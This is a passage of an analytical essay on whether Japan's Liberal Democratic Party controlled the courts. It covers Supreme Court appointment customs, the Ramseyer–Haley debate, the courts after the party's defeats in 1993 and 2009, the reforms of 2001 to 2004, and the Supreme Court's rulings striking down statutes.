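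The fifteen justices must approve the General Secretariat's lists before the cabinet sees them, but seem to change them as little as the cabinet does. Shigeo Takii, a former private lawyer who sat on the Court from 2002 to 2006, wrote in his memoirs that he could not recall the justices revising a single personnel proposal. He explained that they rarely knew enough about the candidates to object. His account supports Ramseyer and Rasmusen's view that the Secretariat effectively decides, but it also shows that people can approve a list without having influenced it.

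Since 2003 a commission of eleven members, most of them from outside the judiciary, has also reviewed the candidates. In its first seven years it found 1,277 judges suitable for reappointment or promotion to full judge and 29 unsuitable, and the Supreme Court followed its advice. But the commission publishes neither names nor reasons, so outsiders still can't check whether a judge's politics played a part. When fourteen former trainees asked for clearer standards in 2004, the commission's chair, a retired justice, suggested waiting to see how things developed.

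### The reserved seats

The custom of dividing the Supreme Court's seats among professions is older than the LDP. Repeta traces it to 1947, when American officials wanted private lawyers on the new court because they expected lawyers to care more about individual rights than career judges. A cabinet led by a Socialist chose the first fifteen justices with the help of an advisory committee. The justices were six career judges, five lawyers, a prosecutor, a law professor, a court administrator and a diplomat. Six of the fifteen had sat on the committee that recommended them.

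Later cabinets usually replaced each justice with someone from the same profession, forming successions that Ramseyer and Rasmusen call "lines". In one line, Justice Eriguchi came from the Fukuoka High Court in 1973, and the next four holders of the seat, up to 1997, came from the Tokyo High Court.

Each profession also narrows the field before the cabinet chooses. Haley found that 43 of the 48 career judges who joined the Court between 1947 and 2002 were high court presidents when appointed, 35 of them in Tokyo or Osaka. Some had moved there only shortly before. Toru Miyoshi became president of the Sapporo High Court in 1991, then briefly led the Tokyo High Court before joining the Supreme Court in 1992. Anyone who followed such transfers could guess the next justice. Of the 39 lawyers appointed by 2002, 19 had been presidents or vice presidents of bar associations. Haley knew of no politician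 who had ever sat on the Court.

Even this regularity doesn't rule out political influence, because a cabinet can change a custom once and then benefit from following it. In 1971 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's cabinet gave a lawyer's seat to Buichi Amano, a prosecutor. Another prosecutor replaced Amano when he retired in 1978, and a third followed in 1984. In 1988 the seat passed to a former judge, but the cabinet's next appointee to the Court, three months later, was a prosecutor. Anyone who looked only at the appointments after 1971 would see prosecutors keeping their customary place on the Court.

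Haley partly anticipated this objection. He thought political selection was most likely in the lawyers' seats, because the bar had many candidates, weak discipline and a history of progressive politics. The 1971 change therefore fits an exception he allowed for, but it does not fit his broader statement that party considerations had played no part in appointments since the first justices.

### Yaguchi's visit to the prime minister

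Haley's main example of how the system worked is the appointment of Ryohachi Kusaba as chief justice in February 1990. About two months earlier, Chief Justice Koichi Yaguchi, who was soon to retire, visited the official residence of Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu, the LDP's leader, to tell him whom the judiciary wanted as its next head. The courts' main administrators, all career judges, had taken part in the choice. Kaifu did not object, and the cabinet appointed Kusaba.

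Haley takes the story from a book by reporters at the newspaper *Mainichi*. An official told them that the politicians would not know who the candidates were and could not find out whether they were suitable. The official said the Supreme Court had looked into it and added, "We trust their judgment." Haley adds that every chief justice since 1962 had reached the post by a similar procedure.

The official's remark is more informative than Kaifu's silence, because a prime minister who knew nothing about the candidates could hardly have checked their politics. But Kaifu had reason to trust these judges. The LDP had governed for thirty-four years, and its cabinets had appointed every justice then on the Court, including Yaguchi.

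### A good butler needs no orders

Ramseyer and Rasmusen think Haley looks for the wrong kind of evidence. They illustrate anticipated reaction with an English lord's butler, who knows what his employer wants and does it before being asked. A visitor therefore can't tell who is in charge from the lack of orders. Similarly, a prime minister who could choose the chief justice did not need to telephone the Secretariat. On this argument, Yaguchi brought Kaifu a name in 1990 that he already knew Kaifu would accept.

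An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Candidates range from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). The prime minister prefers a candidate at 8 and could get one by refusing the judges' nominee, but that would cause a damaging public dispute. If that damage is as bad for the prime minister as a candidate 2 points away from the ideal, the prime minister will accept anyone from 6 to 10. The judges know this and propose the acceptable candidate closest to their own favorite.

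| Judges' favorite | Damage from a refusal | Candidates the prime minister accepts | Judges' proposal | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 to 10 | 6 | None |
| 4 | 5 | 3 to 10 | 4 | None |
| 7 | 2 | 6 to 10 | 7 | None |

If the judges favor a 4 and a refusal does little damage, the prime minister's power leads them to choose a candidate two points further to the right without anyone telling them to. This is Ramseyer and Rasmusen's account. If public trust in the courts makes a refusal very damaging, the judges get the candidate they want, as Haley believes. They also get their candidate if they favor a 7, because they and the prime minister largely agree. The cabinet approves every name in all three cases, so we cannot tell from its approvals which account is right.

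Haley complains that the butler theory is almost impossible to prove or disprove. This is a fair criticism of the argument from silence, but it also applies to his own use of the approved lists. And the two accounts do differ on what judges would do if they disagreed with the party.

### What evidence could separate the accounts

The most direct evidence would be a record of what politicians and judges said to each other before an appointment, and some exists for Kazuto Ishida's appointment as chief justice in January 1969. Repeta reports that Tokutaro Kimura, an 82-year-old former justice minister and fierce anti-communist, visited Prime Minister Sato in December 1968, and that some accounts say the visit turned Sato against the liberal scholar Jiro Tanaka. Sato noted in his diary that Ishida had the prosecutors' support and was a master of kendo.

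The outgoing chief justice had also recommended Ishida, so politicians and judges supported the same man. But Sato clearly knew of Ishida and did not simply trust the recommendation. The 1969 succession fits Haley's description of the procedure but not his claim that politics played no part in it.

In the example, the judges know exactly whom the prime minister will accept. Real judges may get this wrong, and a refusal then shows everyone where the limit lies. The cabinet's rejection of Yorihiro Naito in 1972 shows that Ishida could not put anyone he wanted on the Supreme Court. It is weaker evidence about 1990, because the radical movements that had alarmed the LDP had faded by then.

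Researchers can also look for cases where the LDP wanted a ruling that senior judges and most voters did not. Haley faults Ramseyer and Rasmusen for not isolating such cases. For instance, the ban on door-to-door canvassing helped LDP incumbents, but the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld it and many voters probably preferred not to be canvassed, so a judge who struck it down offended all of them. Haley writes that nobody would dispute Ramseyer and Rasmusen's findings if they replaced "the LDP" with "senior judges and most Japanese".

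Their best reply is the timing of penalties in the malapportionment cases, although changes in the Supreme Court's precedents could also explain that timing. The LDP's survival depended on giving voters most of what they wanted, so there may be too few cases in which the party clearly disagreed with both voters and judges for statistics to settle the question.

Ramseyer (2009) found that prime ministers from outside the LDP did not appoint justices with different policy preferences. If judges served whoever governed, these prime ministers should have received or demanded a different kind of nominee. The finding is easier to explain by custom than by obedience to politicians, though the non-LDP governments were short-lived coalitions.

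It also matters whether Japanese judges were conservative before the LDP existed. Haley (2013), in *The Role of Courts in "Making" Law in Japan*, argues that they were, in a sense he calls communitarian. From the early twentieth century, judges refused to enforce rights in the new civil code when doing so would have broken up an established relationship. They protected tenants against landlords who relied on the letter of the lease. In 1915 the highest court gave some legal protection to wives whose marriages had not yet been registered. Registration then required the consent of the head of the household.

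Haley sees the same attitude after the war, when courts required employers to have good cause for dismissing workers and made it hard for one spouse to end a marriage alone. He thinks the judges disliked letting anyone expel a member from a community, such as a village, a family or a company. The legal scholar Frank Upham had described some of the same rulings as liberal and ahead of public opinion. Haley thinks their disagreement is mostly about words, except on rulings about discrimination against women at work, in which judges applied equality rules that the American occupation had introduced.

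This history weakens any claim that Japanese judges were cautious only because the LDP rewarded caution. They already had a conservative tradition that could have suited the LDP. But the communitarian rulings mostly concern private disputes, while Ramseyer and Rasmusen's argument is about political ones. We cannot infer from judges' dislike of evicting tenants how they would have ruled on the Self-Defense Forces or electoral districts if the party had had no power over appointments.

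### Two outside readers of the dispute

In the title of his 2005 review of the exchange, Upham asked whether Japan's judges were political lackeys or faithful public servants. In a later essay, *In Search of a Rule of Law Model?*, Upham (2023) comes closer to the second description. He argues that Japan is a better model of the rule of law than the United States because its judges apply rules consistently whatever their politics. Even if the judges are conservative, he reasons, they will rule conservatively only where the rules are unclear and follow them everywhere else.

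Upham refers to the rules as interpreted by the General Secretariat, which he describes as a self-selecting elite. This supports Haley's view of who manages the judges, but it doesn't explain why the Secretariat prefers one interpretation to another. Consistency doesn't explain it either, because a court system that reliably deferred to the ruling party would also be consistent.

Tokiyasu Fujita was a professor of administrative law before serving on the Supreme Court from 2002 to 2010. His mentor was Jiro Tanaka, whom Sato passed over in 1969. In *The Supreme Court of Japan*, Fujita (2011) recalls that he expected to join a rigid and conservative court, and that colleagues told him they looked forward to his dissents. But he found the other justices more liberal than he had imagined. During his time there, the Court overturned a 44-year-old precedent that had kept people from challenging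 certain land-use plans.

Fujita finds Haley's criticism of Ramseyer persuasive, at least on direct influence. He also offers a non-political reason for appointing justices in their sixties. Career judges regard the Supreme Court as the last step of a career based partly on seniority, so promoting a judge of 55 would upset the seniority order, and much younger lawyers or professors would look out of place beside the judges. This explains the justices' ages as well as Ramseyer's theory does, although the LDP would have had little reason to change a custom that suited it.

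Fujita reports that the Secretariat considers lower-court judges' personality and ability to cooperate as well as their legal skill. He believes political views now matter only if they are extreme, whether left or right. He says an official rejected his idea for a committee to advise trial judges on a new statute because judges might take its advice as pressure from above.

Fujita concedes that the courts once overreacted to the left, and that in the late 1960s and early 1970s the ruling party may at least have appeared to control the Supreme Court. He never worked in the Secretariat, and he joined the Court nine years after the LDP's unbroken rule had ended. His account is good evidence about the courts of the 2000s, but most of what Ramseyer and Rasmusen studied happened earlier. One of his predictions bears directly on their theory. He expects that even a progressive majority in the Diet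 would not lead the Court to strike down many more laws, because justices hesitate to overrule elected representatives of any party.

### Judges who policed themselves to keep politicians out

A third possibility, between LDP control and complete self-government, is that senior judges disciplined their juniors so that politicians would have no excuse to do it themselves. Haley partly accepts this view, writing that individual judges "function within the shadow of potential political intrusion". On this view, the cabinet's unused power of appointment makes judicial administrators more careful to keep the courts competent, neutral and trusted.

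The events of 1969 fit this view well. In March the justice minister suggested using the Diet's control of the courts' budget to change how judges ruled. On 22 April the LDP announced its inquiry into the courts. The next day all fifteen justices held an emergency meeting, then publicly warned that interference in personnel matters or pending cases would be a serious problem. Repeta thinks the protest held off direct intervention for a time. Over the next two years, the Secretariat itself acted against the Young Jurists League, which removed much of what the LDP had complained about.

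Senior judges also needed their colleagues' cooperation, which limited how they could police the judiciary. Haley reports that more than a third of Japan's judges openly protested when Yasuaki Miyamoto lost his post. The Secretariat afterwards relied on postings and promotions, which caused no such outcry. If the judiciary had cared only about the LDP's wishes, it would have had less reason to change its methods.

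Under the insurance theory, self-policing lets a dominant party influence the courts without doing anything, as long as it controls appointments and is likely to keep that control for a long time. If the LDP and the Socialists had alternated in office, senior judges who purged leftists under the LDP would have angered the next government, so enforcing neutrality against both sides would have been safer. Because the LDP seemed permanent, they had to worry only about its complaints.

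A single refusal is also more valuable to a party that expects to stay in power. In the example, a prime minister who rejects a nominee suffers the damage once, but the judges remember the limit at every later vacancy. A party that expects to leave office soon would suffer the same damage, while the judges' later caution would mostly benefit its rivals.

If the LDP had wanted to insure itself against future rivals, it could have given up some of this power, for example by letting an independent committee choose Supreme Court candidates. It could have modeled this on the committee of 1947, which a change in the law had abolished from January 1948, before the LDP existed. Repeta notes that later proposals for a new committee failed. When Japan created the commission for lower-court judges in 2003, it left Supreme Court appointments unchanged. This is what the insurance theory predicts of a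 secure party, although the judiciary also had reasons to prefer a private arrangement that it dominated.

### Appointments since 2012

The LDP returned to government under Shinzo Abe in December 2012, and Abe remained prime minister until September 2020. At the usual rate of vacancies, that was long enough to replace the whole Supreme Court.

Early in 2017 Abe's cabinet appointed to the Supreme Court Atsushi Yamaguchi, a professor of criminal law who had registered as a lawyer only the year before. He counted as one of the Court's lawyers, but the Japan Federation of Bar Associations had not recommended him. In 2023 Upham described the division of seats as unvarying. That is roughly true of the number of seats each profession holds, but a cabinet can keep a seat for a lawyer without letting the bar choose who fills it.

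Yamaguchi was a prominent scholar, not a party figure, so his appointment is clearer evidence that the cabinet used its discretion than that it had a political motive. Abe's cabinets also appointed Yuko Miyazaki, a lawyer, and Katsuya Uga, a law professor. In June 2021 both dissented when the Court upheld the rule that married couples must share a surname, a rule many LDP conservatives wanted to keep.

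## What changed when the party lost power

The LDP lost office in August 1993 and again in September 2009. Each time, its hold on elections weakened suddenly while the judges, the General Secretariat and the rules on promotion stayed the same, which makes the defeats useful natural experiments. If Japan's courts were weak because one party expected to govern indefinitely, they should have changed at least a little once that expectation proved wrong.

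### Three prime ministers in thirty months

By 1993 the LDP faced a recession, a series of bribery scandals and voters who resented its new sales tax. Ichiro Ozawa, once a likely prime minister, engineered a no-confidence vote and led his faction out of the party. In the July election the LDP won 223 of 511 lower-house seats, and its rivals formed a coalition under Morihiro Hosokawa, who had recently left the LDP.

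Hosokawa governed for eight months and his successor, Tsutomu Hata, for about two. In June 1994 the LDP returned to the cabinet by helping to elect an old opponent, the Socialist leader Tomiichi Murayama, as prime minister. Ryutaro Hashimoto of the LDP replaced Murayama in January 1996.

The LDP was out of the cabinet for less than eleven months. Murayama's Socialists had won only 70 seats in 1993, so he depended on the LDP, which was three times as large. According to Ramseyer, Murayama dropped his party's opposition to the Self-Defense Forces and the American security treaty as soon as he took office, and he appointed three successive LDP politicians as minister of justice.

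### The justices whom Hosokawa and Murayama chose

Hosokawa appointed four Supreme Court justices, Hata none and Murayama five. In *The Case for Managed Judges*, which appeared in final form in 2006, Ramseyer and Rasmusen reasoned that a government wanting to redirect the courts, or to protect them from its successors, would leave visible traces. They looked for three:

1. Younger Supreme Court justices, because a party that may soon lose office wants its appointees to outlast it.
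2. More justices from the universities and the bar, because lawyers on the left had mostly avoided the career judiciary and the civil service under the LDP.
3. Different career patterns in the lower courts, because new politicians would either favor different judges or weaken the Secretariat's control.

The Socialist prime minister Tetsu Katayama set a precedent for appointing younger justices when he filled the whole new court in 1947. His appointees had an average age of 59, and some were only 53.

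Hosokawa and Murayama did not follow Katayama's example. Hosokawa's justices averaged 64.8 years old and Murayama's 62.6, against 64.3 for the justices the LDP had appointed in the previous decade. Ramseyer's 2009 article gives lower averages, 63.0 and 62.2. Hosokawa's average differs mostly because the earlier study lists one justice, Shigeharu Negishi, as 66 and the 2009 article lists him as 61. Negishi was born in 1928 and joined the Court in January 1994, so 66 is much closer. In both studies Murayama's appointees were slightly younger than the LDP's, but five people are too few to show a policy.

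The new prime ministers also kept to the custom of reserving seats for each broad professional group, so the Court gained no extra professors or lawyers. Hosokawa appointed a judge, a prosecutor, a lawyer and Hisako Takahashi, a former labor ministry official who became the first woman on the Court. Murayama appointed two lawyers, a judge, a prosecutor and a diplomat. All nine succeeded someone from the same group.

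Masao Fujii, the judge whom Murayama chose, was already the kind of judge who could expect a seat, since he had become head of the Osaka High Court three months before Murayama took office. He looks like an exception because he had belonged to the Young Jurists League in the 1960s, but he left promptly when the controversy began in 1969, and his career flourished.

Murayama, a Socialist, also had the chance to choose a chief justice in November 1995. The post went to Toru Miyoshi, a career judge whom an LDP cabinet had put on the Court in 1992, so the Secretariat remained under someone the LDP had approved.

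### League members after 1993

To test for changes in the lower courts, Ramseyer and Rasmusen compared judges who had reached the same stage of their careers at different times. Judges who joined around 1958 were in years 25 to 35 of their careers between 1983 and 1993, while those who joined around 1968 reached that stage between 1993 and 2003. The second group was the last to contain League members. The simple averages for time in administrative posts look like this:

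| Share of years 25 to 35 in administrative posts | Joined around 1958 | Joined around 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges outside the League | 69% | 60% |
| League members | 50% | 48% |
| Gap | 19 points | 12 points |

The gap narrowed, but the two groups of judges also differed in education, sex and first posting. The regression adjusted for these differences and used an interaction term to measure how much the effect of League membership changed for the later group. Before 1993, members spent about 1.75 fewer years of the decade in administrative posts than comparable judges. The interaction term was 0.028, which would reduce that difference to about 1.5 years, but it was far from statistically significant.

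Ramseyer and Rasmusen conclude that the career penalty for League members survived the LDP's defeat, but their data show only that these judges' careers did not visibly recover. The regression covers 134 judges, and the original penalty is significant only at the 10 percent level. The standard error of the change in the penalty is about 0.13, or 1.3 years out of a decade, so the results are also compatible with a penalty that disappeared after 1993 or one that doubled.

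A larger sample of judges in mid-career gives firmer evidence that a penalty had existed. League members spent about 1.1 fewer years in administrative posts than other judges during years 15 to 25 of their careers, which for them all fell before 1993. This finding concerns which posts judges held, not how long they waited to become division chiefs, so it is compatible with Fukumoto and Masuyama's criticism of the promotion study. Ramseyer summarises an early draft of their work as finding that leftist judges had more difficulty getting onto the track to prestigious posts but were not promoted more slowly once they were on it.

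The rest of the personnel system also changed little. The Secretariat still favored judges who had passed the entrance examination quickly and those who had started at the Tokyo District Court. Of the University of Tokyo graduates who joined in 1998, 63 percent began there, compared with 30 percent in the earlier classes studied. These figures do not suggest that politicians had loosened the Secretariat's control.

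### Recruits and resignations

Political uncertainty could also have affected whether lawyers chose to become or remain judges. A conservative graduate might hesitate to join a court system that the left could soon control. A left-leaning graduate might also hesitate, because the LDP could return to power and the Secretariat still had its staff from the years of LDP rule. In their 2007 study, Ramseyer and Rasmusen therefore predicted that after 1993 the courts would attract fewer talented recruits and lose more of their existing judges.

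They compared 1,605 randomly chosen private lawyers with all 2,502 judges hired between 1971 and 2001, and estimated how the chance of becoming a judge depended on a graduate's university and examination record. They adjusted for judges' starting pay and the volume of foreign trade, which affects demand for lawyers at Tokyo's prestigious international firms. A University of Tokyo degree raised the chance of becoming a judge by 3.3 percentage points before 1993 and lowered it by 3.7 points afterwards.

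However, the courts were also hiring more judges each year, and a larger intake will normally include weaker candidates. When the comparison is limited to the fifty judges with the best examination records from each year, the fall in the courts' appeal to Tokyo graduates is less than half as large. New judges' average number of examination failures even fell slightly, from 4.2 to about 4.0.

The fall in recruits from Kyoto University came too early to be an effect of the LDP's defeat. Kyoto graduates made up 11 percent of new judges in the early 1970s and about 5 percent in the late 1980s. In 1991 and 1992, while the LDP still governed, their share was 0.6 percent.

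The evidence on resignations is similarly mixed. In Ramseyer and Rasmusen's fullest survival analysis, judges were significantly more likely to leave after 1993. They were less likely to leave in a simpler version that did not adjust for the size of the judiciary or the demand for private lawyers. The adjustments are reasonable, since a growing court system offers more chances of promotion, but the result depends on them. Early departures had also begun to rise in the late 1980s, and talented judges left at about the same rate as others. Ramseyer and Rasmusen call their evidence only mildly supportive.

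### How the new justices voted

Supreme Court justices can vote without fear for their careers, so Ramseyer (2009) used their votes to infer what kind of people the non-LDP prime ministers had chosen. If Hosokawa and Murayama had appointed reformers, those justices should have disagreed with the LDP's appointees.

Ramseyer examined the published opinions of justices appointed between 1983 and 1995, covering each justice's first three years on the Court. LDP appointees wrote an average of 1.43 dissents, Hosokawa's appointees 1.25 and Murayama's 1.60. These differences were not significant in the regression. A justice's previous career mattered much more than the appointing prime minister. Former lawyers wrote 2.38 dissents on average, former judges 0.75 and former prosecutors 0.40.

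He then looked at twelve cases that the full Court decided between 1993 and 2002 with at least one dissent or separate concurrence. These were among its most politically charged cases. The justices in each group often disagreed among themselves, and the reformers' appointees agreed with LDP appointees about as often as with one another.

Because dissents are rare in Japan, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The nine justices appointed by Hosokawa and Murayama together wrote only thirteen dissents in the period studied. Counting dissents also gives the same weight to a disagreement over a technical point of commercial law as to one over civil liberties. Even so, the study makes it unlikely that the two prime ministers deliberately filled the Court with political allies.

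### Does the lack of change count against the theory?

On a simple reading, the theory failed, because the LDP learned that it could lose power but did not make judges more independent when it returned to office. It kept appointing justices in their sixties and left the Secretariat in charge of judges' careers.

The first two governments after 1993 were a poor test, though. The non-LDP prime ministers did not have a majority of appointees on the Supreme Court until September 1995, and the LDP regained the premiership four months later. It had been out of that office for less time than one ordinary three-year judicial posting, so a district judge who expected the LDP to return had good reason to wait.

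Ramseyer also suggests that the reformers may have deliberately chosen not to interfere with the courts. Many observers in 1993 expected two large parties to alternate in power. If Hosokawa and Murayama expected this too, they might have left the courts alone in the hope that the LDP would later do the same. But indifference would have produced the same appointments, and there is no evidence that either prime minister was trying to begin such a bargain. The theory is also hard to test if both interference and inaction are treated as support for it.

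The LDP's behavior after 1996 is harder to explain, because it had the time and, apparently, the motive to change the courts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen offer several explanations. The LDP may have expected its rivals to control judges whatever it did, so restraint would have gained it nothing. It may also have thought that the existing customs already protected it. Suddenly appointing fifty-year-old justices would have extended the party's influence, but it would also have encouraged its successors to treat the Court as a political prize. Appointing older justices from the usual professions, chosen from a conservative judiciary, was safer for a conservative party.

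That argument is plausible. If the LDP trusted the Secretariat to remain conservative under other governments, it did not need to free trial judges from the Secretariat as insurance against losing power. It could lose an election without losing much influence over the courts. The experience of 1993 to 1996, when a Socialist prime minister changed nothing, would have reassured it.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen's last explanation is that LDP leaders may have felt safer than outsiders thought they were, and the two scholars end by asking readers to judge in ten years whether they had guessed correctly. The LDP suffered a crushing defeat in 2009, but by 2016 it had been back in office for more than three years with large majorities. If its leaders felt safe in 2005, they failed to foresee the 2009 defeat but were mostly right about the decade as a whole.

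### The case for managed judges

The system may also have survived because it worked. Ramseyer and Rasmusen call Japan's judges "managed" because a personnel office monitors their work and rewards the good ones, and they argue that this benefits ordinary citizens. They count barely 3,000 judges in Japan, compared with 27,000 judges and magistrates in the United States, which has about twice the population. Japanese courts nevertheless decided 55 percent of their cases within a year and 78 percent within two years, compared with 65 and 85 percent in American federal trial courts. Many American state courts were much slower than the federal ones.

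The main explanation proposed for this is predictability. People usually go to court when both sides are optimistic about winning. Suppose a claim is worth 10 million yen and a trial would cost each side 1 million. If the plaintiff sees a 70 percent chance of winning, the plaintiff will accept no less than 6 million. If the defendant puts that chance at 40 percent, the defendant will pay no more than 5 million, and the case goes to trial. But if judges treat similar cases alike, both sides may agree on a chance of about 55 percent. The plaintiff would then accept anything above 4.5 million and the defendant would pay up to 6.5 million, so they can settle.

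Ramseyer and Rasmusen think managing judges does little political harm, because so few lawsuits are political. In those few, they argue, managed judges mostly give voters what the majority wanted, because the governing party must win elections. They dismiss the worry about minorities, arguing that a majority unwilling to protect a minority would be unlikely to appoint judges who would.

The authors admit that the link between management and efficiency goes beyond their data. Japan may have needed fewer judges partly because it had so few lawyers. Until 1991 the government admitted only about 500 people a year to the Legal Training and Research Institute, which made it harder to sue. The appeal to majority rule is weakest for electoral districts, where the LDP's advantage came from giving some voters more weight than others.

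The efficiency argument explains only part of what the LDP kept, even if it is right about ordinary cases. It gives any government, left or right, a reason to keep the Secretariat, which may be why none has tried to abolish it. But it does not explain a political penalty for judges on a 1969 membership list, because a personnel office can reward speed and consistency without imposing one.

### The reforms of 2001 to 2004

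The largest changes to the courts came under LDP-led governments a few years after the party returned to power. In 1999 the government set up a thirteen-member Justice System Reform Council, which reported in June 2001. If the LDP was belatedly strengthening the courts to protect itself against a future loss of power, these changes should show evidence of it.

The council called the way cabinets choose Supreme Court justices "not necessarily transparent" but proposed no specific change. For the lower courts, it wanted an outside body to review candidates. The Supreme Court responded in 2003 by creating the advisory commission on lower-court appointments.

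The commission appears stricter than the old system. Foote reports that in its first seven years, the commission found 44 applicants for assistant judge unsuitable and 770 suitable, a rejection rate of about 5 percent. In the previous fifteen years, the courts had rejected only nine of more than 1,400 applicants. But the older figure leaves out candidates who withdrew after a private warning, so the real change may be much smaller.

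The commission offers little political insurance. The Supreme Court appoints its members, and the Secretariat prepares its lists, reports on the candidates and supplies its staff. The commission's advice does not bind the Court and covers only whether someone should become or remain a judge. The Secretariat still decides postings and pay steps.

Two other reforms fit the insurance theory somewhat better. A 2004 revision of the law on suits against the government allowed more people to sue and gave them more time, which would help any party out of office. Another 2004 law brought citizens into trials for serious crimes. Since 2009, panels of three career judges and six citizens have normally heard these cases, and the Secretariat can't use job postings to influence the citizens as it can with the judges. However, these trials rarely involve issues that political parties contest.

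The timing does not show that fear of defeat produced any of these changes. Foote notes that demands for openness affected every part of Japanese government in those years. A council with a broad remit would probably have considered the courts anyway. A party mainly worried about its rivals would have started by limiting the cabinet's power to choose Supreme Court justices, since a rival would inherit that power.

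### The Democratic Party government, 2009 to 2012

The Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ), a center-left party, won 308 of 480 lower-house seats in August 2009, a postwar record at the time. It governed until December 2012 under prime ministers Yukio Hatoyama, Naoto Kan and Yoshihiko Noda. This period was a better test than 1993 because one party led the government for more than three years without sharing power with the LDP.

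Retirements and two deaths allowed the DPJ's cabinets to fill ten of the Supreme Court's fifteen seats. All ten appointees were in their sixties, and the seats stayed with the same professions. For example, Kiyoko Okabe, a law professor and former judge, replaced Tokiyasu Fujita, another law professor. Okabe was the last of the ten to retire, in March 2019, so although the DPJ had appointed a majority of the Court, its appointees stayed only a few years after it lost power.

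The DPJ never got to choose a chief justice. An LDP cabinet had appointed Hironobu Takesaki in November 2008, less than a year before the party's defeat, and he stayed until 2014. The appointment looks like a precaution against losing power, particularly because Takesaki had not first served as an ordinary justice. But he was 64, a typical age for a new chief justice, and the judiciary had its own reasons to want him, since he had been Secretary General while officials were designing the lay judge trials that began in 2009.

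The Secretariat's habits did not change either. In October 2009 an article in the bar federation's journal listed likely reasons why the advisory commission had found candidates unsuitable. They included poor grades, a backlog of cases, arrogance towards litigants and serious illness, and none was political. In December, less than three months after the DPJ took office, the commission's members declared that even the suspicion of a leak threatened trust in their work. The article had named no candidates, and the federation replied that its author had relied on public guidelines, information from lawyers and inference.

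The DPJ had a strong reason to want protection from a future LDP government, since the LDP had governed for almost all of the previous half-century. Yet it neither insulated the lower courts nor tried to control them. It may have lacked the capacity for a large court reform, because it lost its upper-house majority in July 2010 and the earthquake and nuclear accident of March 2011 then dominated its agenda. But it also didn't appoint younger justices or more professors, which it could have done without a new statute.

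The LDP's conduct in opposition fits insurance theory even less well. In April 2012 it published a draft constitution that would have let an ordinary law set the length of lower-court judges' terms, which the present constitution fixes at ten years. The draft would also have explicitly allowed judges' pay to be cut in line with cuts for other public servants. A party worried about how its rivals would treat judges would normally want stronger guarantees. The LDP may already have expected to win the next election, which it won that December.

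### The majorities lost in 2024 and 2025 and the 2026 election

The LDP then governed with Komeito, its long-standing partner, for more than a decade before weakening again. In October 2024 it fell to 191 of 465 lower-house seats, and the coalition lost its majority, with 215 seats in total. In July 2025 the coalition also lost its upper-house majority, with 122 of 248 seats. Komeito left the coalition that October, and Sanae Takaichi became prime minister of a minority government with the support of the Japan Innovation Party, a center-right party based in Osaka.

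Takaichi called an early election for 8 February 2026, and the LDP won 316 seats. *高市マジックで壊される民主主義* (2026) ("Democracy broken by Takaichi's magic"), a critical commentary published two days later, calls this the first two-thirds majority for a single party since the war. A majority of that size lets the lower house pass laws over the upper house's objection. The main opposition party, a new alliance of Komeito and the largest center-left party, won 49 seats.

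The Diet re-elected Takaichi on 18 February, according to Quick News Africa's *Takaichi reelected as Japan's 105th Prime Minister* (2026). In October, 57 percent of respondents to a *Yomiuri* poll approved of the cabinet, the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* (2026) reported. Ziegler (2026) wrote in *Japans Opposition ist so tief gespalten wie noch nie* ("Japan's opposition is more deeply divided than ever") that opposition parties were still quarrelling in November.

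The LDP's dominance is less secure than it appears from these numbers. The party won 86 percent of the single-member districts with 49 percent of the district vote, and it won only 37 percent of the party-list vote. The electoral system, which Hosokawa's government introduced in 1994, turns modest shifts in votes into large shifts in seats. A party that gained 125 seats within sixteen months could lose as many just as quickly. Between 1955 and 1993 the LDP rarely faced swings on that scale.

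However, the LDP's periods out of power have been brief. Between August 1993 and December 2026 it was out of the cabinet for about four years, so it held office roughly seven-eighths of the time. In the worked example with two parties, restraint towards the courts stopped being worthwhile once a party's chance of governing rose above about 72 percent. That threshold came from invented numbers, and LDP leaders in 1996 could not have known how the next thirty years would go. But if they expected a similar record, the theory predicts that they would refuse to loosen control of the courts, as they did.

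The period of minority government was too short to test the theory again, since the LDP kept the cabinet throughout, and with it the power to appoint justices. Control of the courts does not appear to have become a significant issue for any party in the 2024 to 2026 elections. When the LDP turned to institutional reform in the autumn of 2026, it sought to cut the number of lower-house seats. The opposition Democratic Party for the People had agreed to the plan by late October, according to Nippon.com's *DPFP OKs LDP's Revised Lower House Seats Cut Plan* (2026).

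## How often the Supreme Court has struck down laws

The Supreme Court held statutes unconstitutional five times between its opening in 1947 and 1993, when the LDP first lost power. It has done so nine times since, all after 2000. The latest ruling came on 18 February 2026, when the Court struck down a rule that had barred people under adult guardianship from working as security guards. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Rules Work-Bar Provision Unconstitutional* counts it as the fourteenth such decision since the war.

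| Year | What the Court struck down |
|---|---|
| 1973 | Heavier penalties for killing a parent |
| 1975 | Minimum distance between pharmacies |
| 1976 | Lower-house districts used in 1972 |
| 1985 | Lower-house districts used in 1983 |
| 1987 | Limits on dividing jointly owned forests |
| 2002 | Limits on the post office's liability for lost mail |
| 2005 | Limits on voting by citizens living abroad |
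| 2008 | Denial of nationality to some children born outside marriage |
| 2013 | Smaller inheritances for children born outside marriage |
| 2015 | Part of the six-month wait before a woman could remarry |
| 2022 | Exclusion of citizens abroad from retention votes on justices |
| 2023 | Sterilisation as a condition of legally changing gender |
| 2024 | The former eugenics law |
| 2026 | The ban on security work for people under guardianship |

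Japan's Supreme Court has struck down very few laws by international standards. *Why Has Judicial Review Failed in Japan?* (Law 2011) compares the eight Japanese cases up to that time with more than 600 in Germany, whose constitutional court is slightly younger, and roughly 900 in the United States. State laws and local ordinances make up most of the American figure and inflate the comparison, but the figure also includes 262 acts of Congress, more than thirty times the Japanese total.

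### What the count leaves out

A court can strike down few laws because its judges are timid or because legislators are careful. Suppose two countries each pass 1,000 laws and have judges who are equally willing to overturn a flawed one. In the first country, 50 laws breach the constitution, half of those are challenged in court, and the judges strike down four-fifths of the challenged laws, or 20. In the second, government lawyers remove nine out of ten flaws before enactment, so only five flawed laws pass and, at the same rates, the judges strike down two.

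The count of laws struck down also gives a rule about pharmacies the same weight as the map of electoral districts. In April 1973 the Court struck down a statute for the first time, one that set the penalty for killing a parent. Three weeks later a narrow majority abandoned the Court's earlier protection for public employees who went on strike, a protection that had angered the LDP for years. The count includes only the first of these decisions, so it makes the Court appear to have grown bolder that month.

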